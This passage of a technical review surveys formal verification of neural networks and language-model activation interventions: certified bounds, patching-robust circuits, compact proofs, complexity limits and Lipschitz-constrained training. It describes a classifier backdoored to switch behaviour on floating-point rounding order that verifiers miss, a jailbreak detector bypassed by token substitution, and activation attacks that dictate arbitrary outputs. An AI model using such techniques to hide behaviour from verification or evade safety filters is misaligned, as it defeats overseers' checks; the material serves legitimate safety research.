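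Ataei calculates that in GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates, treating each coordinate separately makes the bound on the second-order part of the variance 767 times too large for a ball. Layer normalisation uses this variance to compute its scale. The ball's radius limits the total change across all coordinates, but the separate bounds in effect let every coordinate change by the full radius at once. Adjusting the slopes of the bounding lines doesn't fix this.

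Shi and colleagues saw the effect in 2020. In a one-layer Yelp model with standard layer normalisation, the average certified radius was only 0.13% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. When they trained a model whose normalisation subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the share rose to 48%, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.5%.

All of their main results, including the table above, use this modified design. The one- to six-layer models in the BuFFeT tests also omit the division by the standard deviation, the image classifiers in *Vertex-Softmax* have no layer normalisation, and Ataei's main tests start after the layer normalisation. The radii in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would do on a standard transformer. A developer can train a new model without the division, but removing it from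 an existing language model would change what the model computes.

### From word embeddings to later layers

Apart from Ataei's tests, these experiments change the network's input, either a word embedding or an image, but the bounds don't require this. The 2020 verifier takes a list of vectors, lets some vary within balls and holds the rest constant. Those vectors can also be the residual stream at a later layer. The causal mask in a language model, which stops each position from attending to later ones, only removes some terms from the attention sums.

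The certified radii don't carry over, because activations at later layers have a different scale from word embeddings and fewer layers remain.

A common objection to these certificates is weaker for activation interventions. Liu and colleagues point out that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words, so the guarantee may cover few changes to the text. An intervention doesn't have to correspond to any text, and it can reach every point in the ball.

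The difficulty of verification also depends on which positions the intervention changes. If it leaves the last position unchanged, that position's query is constant in the next attention layer, so Ataei's exact method applies to each head in that layer, provided the set of possible normalised activations at the other positions has a suitable shape. One layer later, the query is no longer constant because attention has carried the change to the last position. A steering vector added at every position changes every query and key immediately, but the coefficient $\alpha$ is still the only variable the verifier has to track.

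## What has been certified about changes inside trained networks?

The closest existing result to a negative guarantee about an activation intervention comes from Hadad and colleagues' work on circuits in image classifiers. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers run it on an image, replace all the activations outside it, and check that the output hardly changes. Most researchers set the replaced activations to zero or to their averages over training data, so each test covers a single replacement. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the output stays within a tolerance for every replacement in a continuous set.

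### Replacing everything outside a circuit

Let $x$ be an image and $Z$ a region of images around it, in which each input value can change by up to a radius $r$. Running the network on an image $z$ from $Z$ produces activations $a(z)$ outside the circuit. The circuit is patching-robust if

$$|f_C(x;\,a(z))-f(x)|\le\tau\quad\text{for every } z\in Z.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the logit that the untouched network gives the correct class. The term $f_C$ is the same logit when the circuit processes $x$ and every other component takes its value from $a(z)$, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

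A standard verifier can check this using the paired network described earlier. The copy that processes the fixed image $x$ computes the circuit's components normally and takes the rest from the copy that processes $z$. The verifier bounds the resulting logit for the correct class and compares it with the known value $f(x)$.

The earlier two-unit network shows why leaving part of a network alone helps. If the first unit is the circuit, it keeps its output of 1, and the intervention replaces only the second unit. A ReLU output is never negative, so the margin is at least $1+0-0.5=0.5$ however large the region is. When the intervention could change the inputs to both units, the guarantee failed for every radius above 0.75.

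To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and work backwards from the last layer, removing each component only if the verifier α,β-CROWN can prove that the circuit would still be patching-robust without it. They tested classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. TaxiNet's output is a single number, so the tolerance applies to that number.

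| Network | Radius | Tolerance | Components the proof allows to be replaced | Zero-patching circuits that pass | Mean-patching circuits that pass | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | About 14 of 31 neurons | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | About 14 of 48 filters | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | About 6 of 72 filters | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
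| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | About 3 of 8 filters | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

Every circuit found with the verifier necessarily passes, because the procedure removes a component only with a proof. The number of replaceable components is therefore more informative than the 100% success rate. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers interventions on fewer than a tenth of the filters. On MNIST, increasing the radius from 0.005 to 0.05 reduces the number of replaceable neurons from about 20 to about 8.

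The ordinary circuits passed their own tests, which used zeros or averages as replacements, but around half of them fail when the replacement can vary. These percentages exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 2% for TaxiNet and 31% for CIFAR-10. Depending on how those cases would have turned out, the true pass rate for zero-patching circuits on CIFAR-10 could be between 32% and 63%.

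The proof covers a narrower set of perturbations than a ball of activations, because all the replaced values must come from the same image. It doesn't cover a mixture of activations from two images, or a steering vector that pushes activations to values no image in $Z$ produces. The output condition limits only the correct class's logit, so another class's logit could still exceed it. Hadad and colleagues tested a condition on the margin between the top two classes, but only on MNIST and for changes to the image rather than to the patched activations. The paired network would also let the verifier check that margin for patched activations.

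These are small vision models. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and none of the four is a transformer.

### Attention and next tokens in GPT-2

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with trained language models as large as GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Their perturbation set allows every coordinate of every token's vector to change independently by up to $r$ just before the first layer, the earliest possible point for an activation intervention. The changes are small, with $r$ mostly between 0.0005 and 0.005. In BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, turning any token's vector into another token's would require changing at least one coordinate by 0.030.

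Most of the tests check whether an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token. Others bound how much attention falls on a chosen group of tokens and how evenly a head spreads its attention, or check whether the model's top prediction for the next token stays the same.

They represent the possible activations with a constrained polynomial zonotope. Like the polynomial zonotopes described earlier, it expresses each activation as a polynomial in shared multipliers between −1 and 1. It also requires the multipliers to satisfy equations, which can capture facts such as attention weights adding up to 1.

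The product of two polynomials is another polynomial, so multiplying a query by a key introduces no error. In the earlier example, $(2+\delta)(2-\delta)$ becomes exactly $4-\delta^2$. To bound such an expression, Zhang and colleagues take the largest value of each term separately. For

$$p=p_0+\sum_i a_ie_i+\sum_i b_ie_i^2+\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}e_ie_j,$$

the upper limit is

$$p_0+\sum_i|a_i|+\sum_i\max(0,b_i)+\sum_{i<j}|c_{ij}|.$$

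For $4-\delta^2$ this gives 4, the true maximum. The limit is always valid but can be loose when different terms reach their largest values at different points.

Softmax preserves the order of the attention scores, so a proof of which token a head attends to most can skip the softmax. The proof only needs to show that each other token's score minus the top token's score has a negative upper bound. Both scores contain the same query, so part of the uncertainty cancels in the subtraction.

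### Getting past the first layer

Carrying the polynomial through several layers works badly because each layer adds terms and errors that the next layer multiplies together. On a four-layer toy transformer with $r=0.005$, this approach certified 12.5% of the attention tests at the third layer and none at the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat all the layers before the one they are testing as a single function $f$. They compute its Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, at the unperturbed activations $x$. Then

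$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+J\delta+\text{error}.$$

Each column of $J$, multiplied by $r$, becomes one vector of a zonotope. The columns use the same multipliers for all token positions, which preserves the relations between positions. To save computation on GPT-2 small, the method keeps only the 128 largest of 6,144 columns, and one extra vector per token covers the dropped columns and the error. The size of this description doesn't grow with depth. On the toy model, the certified share rose to 95% at the third layer and 85% at the fourth.

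The table compares the share of cases that were certified with the share in which neither random sampling nor an optimiser found a counterexample. "Top attention" means that a head's most attended token stays the same.

| Test | Radius | Certified | No counterexample found | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, top attention, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | Derived |
| GPT-2 small, top attention, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | Sampled |
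| GPT-2 medium, top attention, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | Sampled |
| BERT-tiny, sentiment label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | Sampled |
| GPT-2 small, top next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | Sampled |

The GPT-2 medium row covers 384 attention tests on only three texts, each of which took about 2,700 seconds. Doubling the radius to 0.001 reduced the certified share to 13.5%, while the search still found no counterexample for 83.1% of the tests.

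Computing the Jacobian of all 50,257 next-token logits would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues compute it only for the 20 most likely tokens. For every other token $c$, they bound the change in its logit by $\lVert w_c\rVert$ times the distance that the final activation moves. They certify the top token against the full vocabulary in 20 of 50 cases at a radius of 0.002, 46 at 0.001, and 49 at 0.0005.

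Zhang and colleagues also report that the top token stays ahead of the other 19 likeliest tokens in 45 of the 50 cases at radius 0.002. They inferred this number rather than counting it separately. The search found no counterexample in 45 cases, but 25 of these had no full-vocabulary certificate. They assume that all 25 passed the check against the likeliest tokens and failed only on the rest of the vocabulary.

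### Which of these results are proofs?

The zonotope is guaranteed to contain every reachable activation only if its extra vector is large enough to cover the error. The size needed depends on how much the derivatives can change anywhere in the perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues measure the change at 30 sampled points, take the largest value and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. As with a Lipschitz constant estimated from test points, the true maximum could lie between the samples. The results beyond the first layer are therefore estimates, even though the rest of the calculation is rigorous.

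The full-vocabulary result depends on a second estimate, of how far the final activation can move. The inequality for the unlikely tokens is exact, but this distance is estimated from 20 sampled perturbations and doubled for safety. Random sampling is a poor way to find a worst case in thousands of dimensions. Suppose an output were the sum of 6,144 coordinates, each of which could move by $r$. The sum could move by $6{,}144r$, but 20 random choices of signs would rarely move it by more than $250r$, and doubling that gives only $500r$.

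With a safety factor of 1.5, the method wrongly certified two GPT-2 cases in which an optimiser then changed the top token. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, which removed both false certificates and lowered the certified share at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They report no further contradictions in 450 tests of final outputs (150 inputs at three radii each). This is useful evidence, but the tests include the cases used to choose the new factor.

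Zhang and colleagues defend the sampled error term by pointing out that a strict upper limit exists and that their estimate is at most 1.33% of it on the toy model. But an estimate far below a valid limit can still be below the true error. At the fourth layer with $r=0.005$, the strict limit is 124.68 and the estimate is 0.061, so the true error could be 2,000 times the estimate and still be within the limit. Replacing the estimate with the strict limit would make the result a proof, but would probably leave very little certified.

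Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile with certification. At the fourth layer of the toy model, the method certified 85% of the top-attention tests at radius 0.005, but only 80% survived a search for counterexamples. A certified case can have no counterexample, so the certified share cannot exceed the surviving share if both were measured on the same tests.

A larger discrepancy appears at GPT-2's first layer, where the method uses no sampled error term. For the amount of attention on a chosen token, the method certified 95.4% of cases at radius 0.001, while the optimiser's search found no harmful perturbation in 89.0%. At 0.005 the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the optimiser found harmful perturbations in cases that their method had certified, which would make those certificates false. Unless the two tests measured slightly different properties,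 the calculation must contain an error.

The top-attention results at the first layer have no such conflict, and the formula behind them is a valid proof. They are the strongest part of the work. However, the description of the toy-model tests also mentions a local optimiser, and a maximum found that way is a proof only if it is the global maximum.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the standard verifier α-CROWN, which needs no sampled error term, on BERT-tiny. It certified 8 of 10 sentiment labels at radius 0.002. The proof is about a modified model, because α-CROWN doesn't support BERT-tiny's activation function and they replaced it with a similar one. The change lowered accuracy on the test sentences from 100% to 90%.

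### What a stable attention pattern rules out

A guarantee that a head keeps attending to the same token does little to constrain the model's output, since the information the head reads there can change. The guarantee can still help test an explanation of how the model works. Earlier interpretability research assigned two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small the same role, attending to an earlier copy of a repeated name. At radius 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified that the first head's most-attended token would stay the same on all 60 sentences tested, but could certify this for the second head on only one.

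A missing certificate doesn't show that the second head's attention can change. But first-layer certificates come close to what search finds, so most of the difference is probably real. The second head was also less consistent before any perturbation, attending to the expected token in only 36 of the 60 sentences.

The method also works with perturbation sets that are large in a few directions. In one test on BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues built the set from five paraphrases of a sentence, with one multiplier for each. Activations could move up to 3,500 times as far as in the small box. At the first layer, they still certified the top token in 43–57% of tests for one head and 0–57% for the other, depending on the sentence. Steering vectors pose a similar problem, since a proof needs to cover long distances but only a few directions.

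### Bounding one layer of a language model

Clamping a feature relies on a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the residual stream only approximately. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on this error in GPT-2 and other language models. They take the convex hull of one layer's activations on a sentence and variants of it. A verifier then bounds how far any coordinate of the reconstruction can differ from the residual stream, for every point in the hull.

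At layer 1 of GPT-2, the median proved limit was below 1. Ladner and Althoff saw changes of about that size in the residual stream when they varied the sentence. At later layers, both the proved limit and the largest error found by search rise, so the autoencoders actually become less accurate. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds cut the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the set.

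Ladner and Althoff build each set directly at its own layer, so the proof may not cover another rewording of the sentence, whose activations could fall outside the hull. This matters less for an activation intervention, since the guarantee is about a stated set of activations. The main limitation is that the proof ends at the same layer, so it shows how far substituting the autoencoder's reconstruction moves the residual stream, but not how that change affects the remaining layers.

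### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The results described so far cover a small region around particular inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove statements about all possible inputs, but for much simpler models. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, a width of 32, and no feed-forward layers or normalisation. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%, and the researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

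Running the model on every input gives the exact answer but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by first working out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to, and the other paths through the model contribute very little.

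The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that the model answers an input correctly if it is correct on a set of simpler inputs, each containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. Checking all such combinations takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than running every input, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

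Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They rely on a simple pattern in the attention scores, where a number's score depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input. In the matrix of scores, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The proofs keep this pattern and use worst-case bounds for everything else.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
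|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking all combinations of three | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cruder bound in the last row loses accuracy because, like interval bounds, it minimises terms separately even when they depend on the same number. The better version first moves most of that dependence into one term, which doubles the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

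Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts is similar to patching them with the most harmful values they could take. If such a proof counts the network's answer to an input as correct, replacing those parts with their values from other inputs would not change that answer. Gross and colleagues didn't set out to study interventions, but their proofs show how explaining the part of a network that produces a behaviour could support a guarantee about what changes to the rest cannot do.

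More detailed explanations generally allowed shorter proofs. Among proofs of the same length, more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds, and the proved accuracy was higher for models whose attention scores followed the main pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation by its accuracy and simplicity.

The method fails when many small unexplained errors combine. The matrix of attention scores is a product of several smaller matrices. Simplifying the finished product leaves a small error, but simplifying each factor first means the proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the errors reinforce each other. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gives no useful guarantee of accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of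 why such errors cancel in practice.

A lower bound on accuracy is also weaker than a guarantee that an output never occurs. With a proved accuracy of 95.3% over 16.8 million inputs, the model could still give any answer on about 790,000 of them.

Later researchers extended the approach to small transformers that perform modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that they also obtained useful limits, and that more detailed explanations again gave better ones. But researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. The paper proposes building proofs from a crosscoder instead, which researchers can train automatically. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of several layers with one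 shared set of features.

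## Why have the proofs not reached large language models?

The strict proofs about trained language models cover single attention heads or single layers of models like GPT-2. Some stronger guarantees cannot be proved because the intervention does produce the behaviour. Even when the behaviour is impossible, proving so is difficult for four reasons. The problem is hard in the worst case, the computed limits are too loose, the calculation takes too much memory and time, and deployed models round their numbers while most proofs assume exact arithmetic.

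### Worst-case hardness

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, the proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The task is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a typical clause is "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". No known algorithm solves every such puzzle quickly.

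A simplified version of the argument turns the puzzle into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the clause above becomes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3\big),$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For each variable, the network also subtracts $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. With $k$ clauses, the output can reach $k$ only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that the output stays below $k$ throughout the box would therefore prove that the puzzle has none, so a complete verifier that was always fast could solve 3-SAT. The same holds for a box of activations.

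For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide such questions, though it can be very slow. Bollig expresses them in linear real arithmetic, a language of linear inequalities in which a computer can decide every statement. Large language models use softmax, whose exponentials cannot be expressed in this language.

The problem gets harder if a guarantee has to cover every text a transformer might read. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any text makes a given transformer produce a chosen answer. They proved that this is undecidable for one class of transformers, so no algorithm answers correctly for every model in the class. Their proof assumes texts of unlimited length and hard attention, where each position reads only from the positions with the highest score. Limiting the text's length or the number of bits per value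 makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete for short texts, and with a fixed number of bits and unlimited length it can take at least exponential time.

In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved an undecidability result for transformers with ordinary softmax attention, only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a model can average over the whole text to find how often each token occurs, then test polynomial inequalities in those counts. Deciding whether some text passes the test can be as hard as deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can do that for every equation.

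Even with fixed precision, the shortest text that a transformer accepts can be extremely long. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) constructs hard-attention transformers whose size grows only polynomially with $n$ but whose shortest accepted text is at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens long. At $n=6$, that is about 18 quintillion tokens. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

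The undecidability results don't apply to a guarantee about the next token when the intervention is on one prompt, because the prompt fixes the number of positions and only the activations vary. They become relevant if the guarantee has to cover prompts of every length.

Verification is still NP-hard, but that result concerns the hardest networks anyone could build, such as ones that encode logic puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. The exact solver Reluplex, for example, settled questions about networks with 300 ReLUs. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their proof relies on transformers that encode enormous counters, so models that can't do this may be easier to verify. The theorems also don't rule out incomplete methods, which can leave some cases undecided. Hardness therefore explains why no fast method can settle every case, but not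 why current methods fail on a particular language model.

### Bounds that grow with depth

Most of those failures come from loose bounds. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the width of interval bounds grows like $\rho^k$ over $k$ layers with weights $W$, where $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W$ with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

Twelve layers that each apply a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, with no non-linear steps, amount to a single rotation. If every input coordinate can move by up to $r$, an output coordinate can move by about $51r$. But interval arithmetic multiplies the width by about 51 at every layer, so its final bound is about $3\times10^{20}\,r$.

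CROWN handles this example exactly because it combines the linear layers before computing any bounds. Its errors come from the non-linear steps. Once a unit's input range is fixed, a method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region can't give a tighter enclosure than the triangle.

The loss can still be large. Suppose two ReLU units receive the same input $y$, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true difference is always zero, but at $y=0$ the triangle allows each output to be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the lower limit on the difference is −0.5. With a thousand such pairs, each with its own input, the total slack is 500. If the true margin is 10, the proof can only guarantee a margin of at least −490, so it fails.

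Branch and bound removes the slack from one pair each time it splits on the sign of that pair's input. To bring the total slack below 10, it must split at least 981 pairs along every branch, which produces at least $2^{981}$ pieces. Merging the identical units beforehand would have made the problem trivial. Real networks rarely contain exact duplicates, but many of their units are related in ways that separate triangles do not capture. To capture some of these relations, α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, extra inequalities that involve several units at once.

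A Lipschitz constant gives a much simpler bound, but the bound is usually far looser because it multiplies together the largest amplification factor of each layer. If that factor is 10 in each of 12 layers, the product is $10^{12}$, and a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only $10^{-11}$.

The true constant can be far smaller, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer amplifies most. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing. The true constant is then 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 10 × 10 = 100.

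### Memory and time

A verifier needs much more memory than the model it verifies. Besides the weights, CROWN stores matrices of coefficients for its backward pass, and α-CROWN stores adjustable slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting this data between two graphics processors (GPUs), both taken from methods for training large models.

Tensor parallelism gives each GPU half of the weights and half of the coefficients. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. The method is harder to apply when a ReLU lies inside a divided block, because the ReLU's bounding lines depend on its input range. Computing that range properly would require a separate backward pass, with communication between the GPUs at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for these ranges instead, which kept the final bounds of their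 six-layer network valid but loosened them by hundreds.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. Each GPU collects the missing half of a layer's weight matrix just before that layer's calculation and discards it afterwards. It does the same arithmetic in the same order as a single GPU would, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide networks, this reduced memory use before the calculation by 80–90%, but peak memory by only 34–39%, because each GPU still holds all the coefficients.

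Neither method divides the slopes, which take up most of the memory during branch and bound. The verifier needs a slope for each unstable unit, with a separate set for each output and each subproblem. In one example, a digit classifier's weights took 1.5 megabytes and its slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so sharding the weights saved no memory, and the extra communication added about 4 megabytes.

A language model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 10,000 hidden units per layer has roughly 320 million hidden units across all positions when it reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Storing one four-byte slope for each would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, for a single output and a single piece of the problem. A batch of 4,096 pieces, the larger size in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, would take up more than 5 terabytes.

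Time is a less absolute barrier, at least for a first bound. CROWN runs a backward pass for every hidden unit, and each pass takes at most roughly as much computation as running the model once on the prompt. Excluding attention, the total is about $4.5\times10^{21}$ operations, or 52 days on a processor that sustains $10^{15}$ operations per second. A large company could do this for one important prompt. But the resulting bound would probably be too loose to prove anything, and tightening it by branch and bound could multiply the running time without limit.

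The largest network in the 2026 verification competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the properties to prove cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The network's size is therefore not a direct measure of difficulty, since changing one pixel leaves most of the early network constant.

The vision transformers in the competition are far smaller than large language models. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and one has about 75,000 parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses a fixed scale after training and so avoids dividing by an uncertain number.

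The competition's rules partly explain these sizes. Each tool runs on one rented machine with at most one GPU, and the time limits for a whole benchmark total at most six hours. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, but the competition results don't show how it would perform on a large computing cluster. The calculation above suggests that more hardware alone would not be enough.

### The arithmetic of the running model

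A verifier could overcome all of this and still prove a property that the deployed model lacks, because computers round after each operation and even the order of a sum can change its result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculated from left to right, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 but $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1, because the computer can't represent $2^{53}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{53}$.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They gave a digit classifier extra neurons that compute sums of this kind and switch on a hidden behaviour if the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. With the same weights and images, the classifier is 98.11% accurate in one setting and 0.11% in another. In one case, the only difference was whether a GPU processed the images one at a time or in batches of ten.

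They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, on these networks. All ten missed the behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order, although the latter did not appear in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried.

The attack requires someone to edit the weights, so it isn't evidence that ordinary models behave this way. But it shows that a method called "sound" is usually sound only for the model's mathematical definition, not for the program that runs. The problem matters for language models because a hosted model normally processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size changes with demand.

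One remedy is to fix the order, precision and rounding of every operation and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then valid for the deployed model. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard when the order can vary.

A proof could instead allow for the largest rounding error that any order of addition can cause. The standard limit on this error is easy to compute, but actual errors partly cancel and are usually thousands of times smaller. For a sum of 4,096 terms, each no larger than 1, the limit in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1. Adding it at every layer would further loosen bounds that are already loose.

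The competition has also had to deal with ordinary rounding. It used to accept counterexamples that broke the conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another found a violation just outside the permitted region, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample's input has to meet its condition exactly, and the organisers rerun the network in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof (Ladner and colleagues).

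### Training models that are easier to bound

So far the verifier has had to work with the model as it is, but developers could train a model so that its bounds are tight. Some changes to the model barely affect accuracy, as Shi and colleagues found when they removed the division from layer normalisation.

Certified training adds a verifier's bound to the training objective, as Gowal and colleagues did with intervals. Developers trained both of the competition's vision transformers on images altered by an attack, and added a small penalty of this kind for one of them. The two models reach 60% and 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while ordinary networks reach well over 90%. The designers also kept the two models shallow and narrow, so the training accounts for only part of the gap.

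For language models, the clearest measure of the cost comes from *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). The researchers limited the size of the weight matrices throughout training, which keeps the product of the layers' factors under control. A small transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. The results for transformers with 145 million parameters, trained on text from the internet, were much less encouraging:

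| Proved Lipschitz bound | Accuracy at predicting the next token |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | 21% |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.4%, the same as an ordinary model |

If the constant for a token's margin were 10, a margin of 5 would certify a radius of 0.5. With a constant of $10^{264}$, the radius would be $5\times10^{-264}$, which is too small to be useful. The researchers had already constrained this model by controlling its weights and training it without layer normalisation.

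The bound of $10^{264}$ is an upper limit, so the model may be much less sensitive. But Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a low constant would harm a transformer. Attention often has to switch sharply from one token to another, and a low constant forces it to spread its weight more evenly. A global constant also covers every possible input, but a guarantee about one prompt and one perturbation set doesn't need that. Limiting the model's sensitivity only around the activations it actually uses might therefore reduce accuracy less.

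State space models, an alternative to transformers, read a text one token at a time and update a fixed-size state. In the simplest kind, the state after token $t$ is

$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the token's embedding. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, uses the fact that earlier changes fade if $A$ shrinks them at every step. Let $a$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$, and $b$ the same for $B$. If $a$ is below 1 and every coordinate of every embedding can move by up to $\delta$, no coordinate of the state can ever move by more than

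$$\frac{\delta b}{1-a}.$$

Thapliyal trained a toy classifier for toxic comments, with eight numbers in its state, and penalised any per-step factor $a$ above 1. The penalty lowered $a$ from 1.091 to 0.999. Over 64 tokens, the first value compounds to about 260 and the second to about 0.94.

| Permitted change $\delta$ | Certified without the penalty | Certified with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 41.0% | 59.2% |
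| 0.001 | 0.3% | 25.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed. But a single typing error typically moves a word's embedding by more than the smaller radius, and the proof covers only this linear model.

Part of the gain may also come from how Thapliyal calculates the bounds. Thapliyal describes interval arithmetic as exact for a linear model, but it loses shared dependence from one step to the next, as in the rotation example. The final score is a weighted sum of all the embeddings, so one could compute its exact range directly. Doing so might certify more comments for the unpenalised model too.

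Thapliyal also applied the penalty to a larger, non-linear detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The proof does not apply to this detector. An attacker with access to the weights got all 30 direct harmful requests past it by replacing a few tokens. A linear classifier that reads only the average of the prompt's embeddings separated harmful from harmless prompts at least as well as the detector on all three benchmarks.

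The linear detector can be certified exactly, contrary to Thapliyal's argument that the recurrent detector is still worth having because the linear one can't be certified. If each coordinate of every embedding moves by at most $\delta$, so does each coordinate of the average, and the score changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights. The certified radius is therefore the absolute value of the score divided by that sum. This certificate requires no special training and doesn't reduce accuracy.

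## How much can activation interventions do when researchers search directly?

If a search finds a $\delta$ in $S$ that produces the forbidden output, a guarantee is possible only for a smaller perturbation set or a narrower definition of the forbidden behaviour. Searches therefore show which guarantees are worth trying to prove.

### What one position can dictate

The natural starting point is Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. Fort changed the activations at the first $a$ token positions, right after the embedding layer. The target was a continuation of $t$ tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and an attempt succeeded if greedy decoding produced exactly those tokens. In eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the longest continuation that succeeded half the time grew in proportion to the number of positions:

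$$t_{\max}=\kappa a.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one position controls. It was about 128 for the open model Pythia-1.4B, so changing one vector could dictate about that many arbitrary tokens in a row. Dividing the model's width by $\kappa$ gives the number of coordinates needed to determine one output token. Fort puts this at about 16 to 25, which roughly fits the five Pythia models, but it was 26 to 48 for the other three models.

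If the intervention can use only a fraction $f$ of the coordinates, or if the same change must produce a different target in each of $n$ contexts, the law becomes

$$t_{\max}=\frac{\kappa f a}{n}.$$

Control also reaches a long way through the text. In Pythia-70M it did not weaken when up to 100 unrelated tokens separated the changed position from the continuation. With 2,000 tokens in between, one position still determined about eight output tokens. (Replacing prompt tokens was far weaker, since it took about eight input tokens to fix one output token.)

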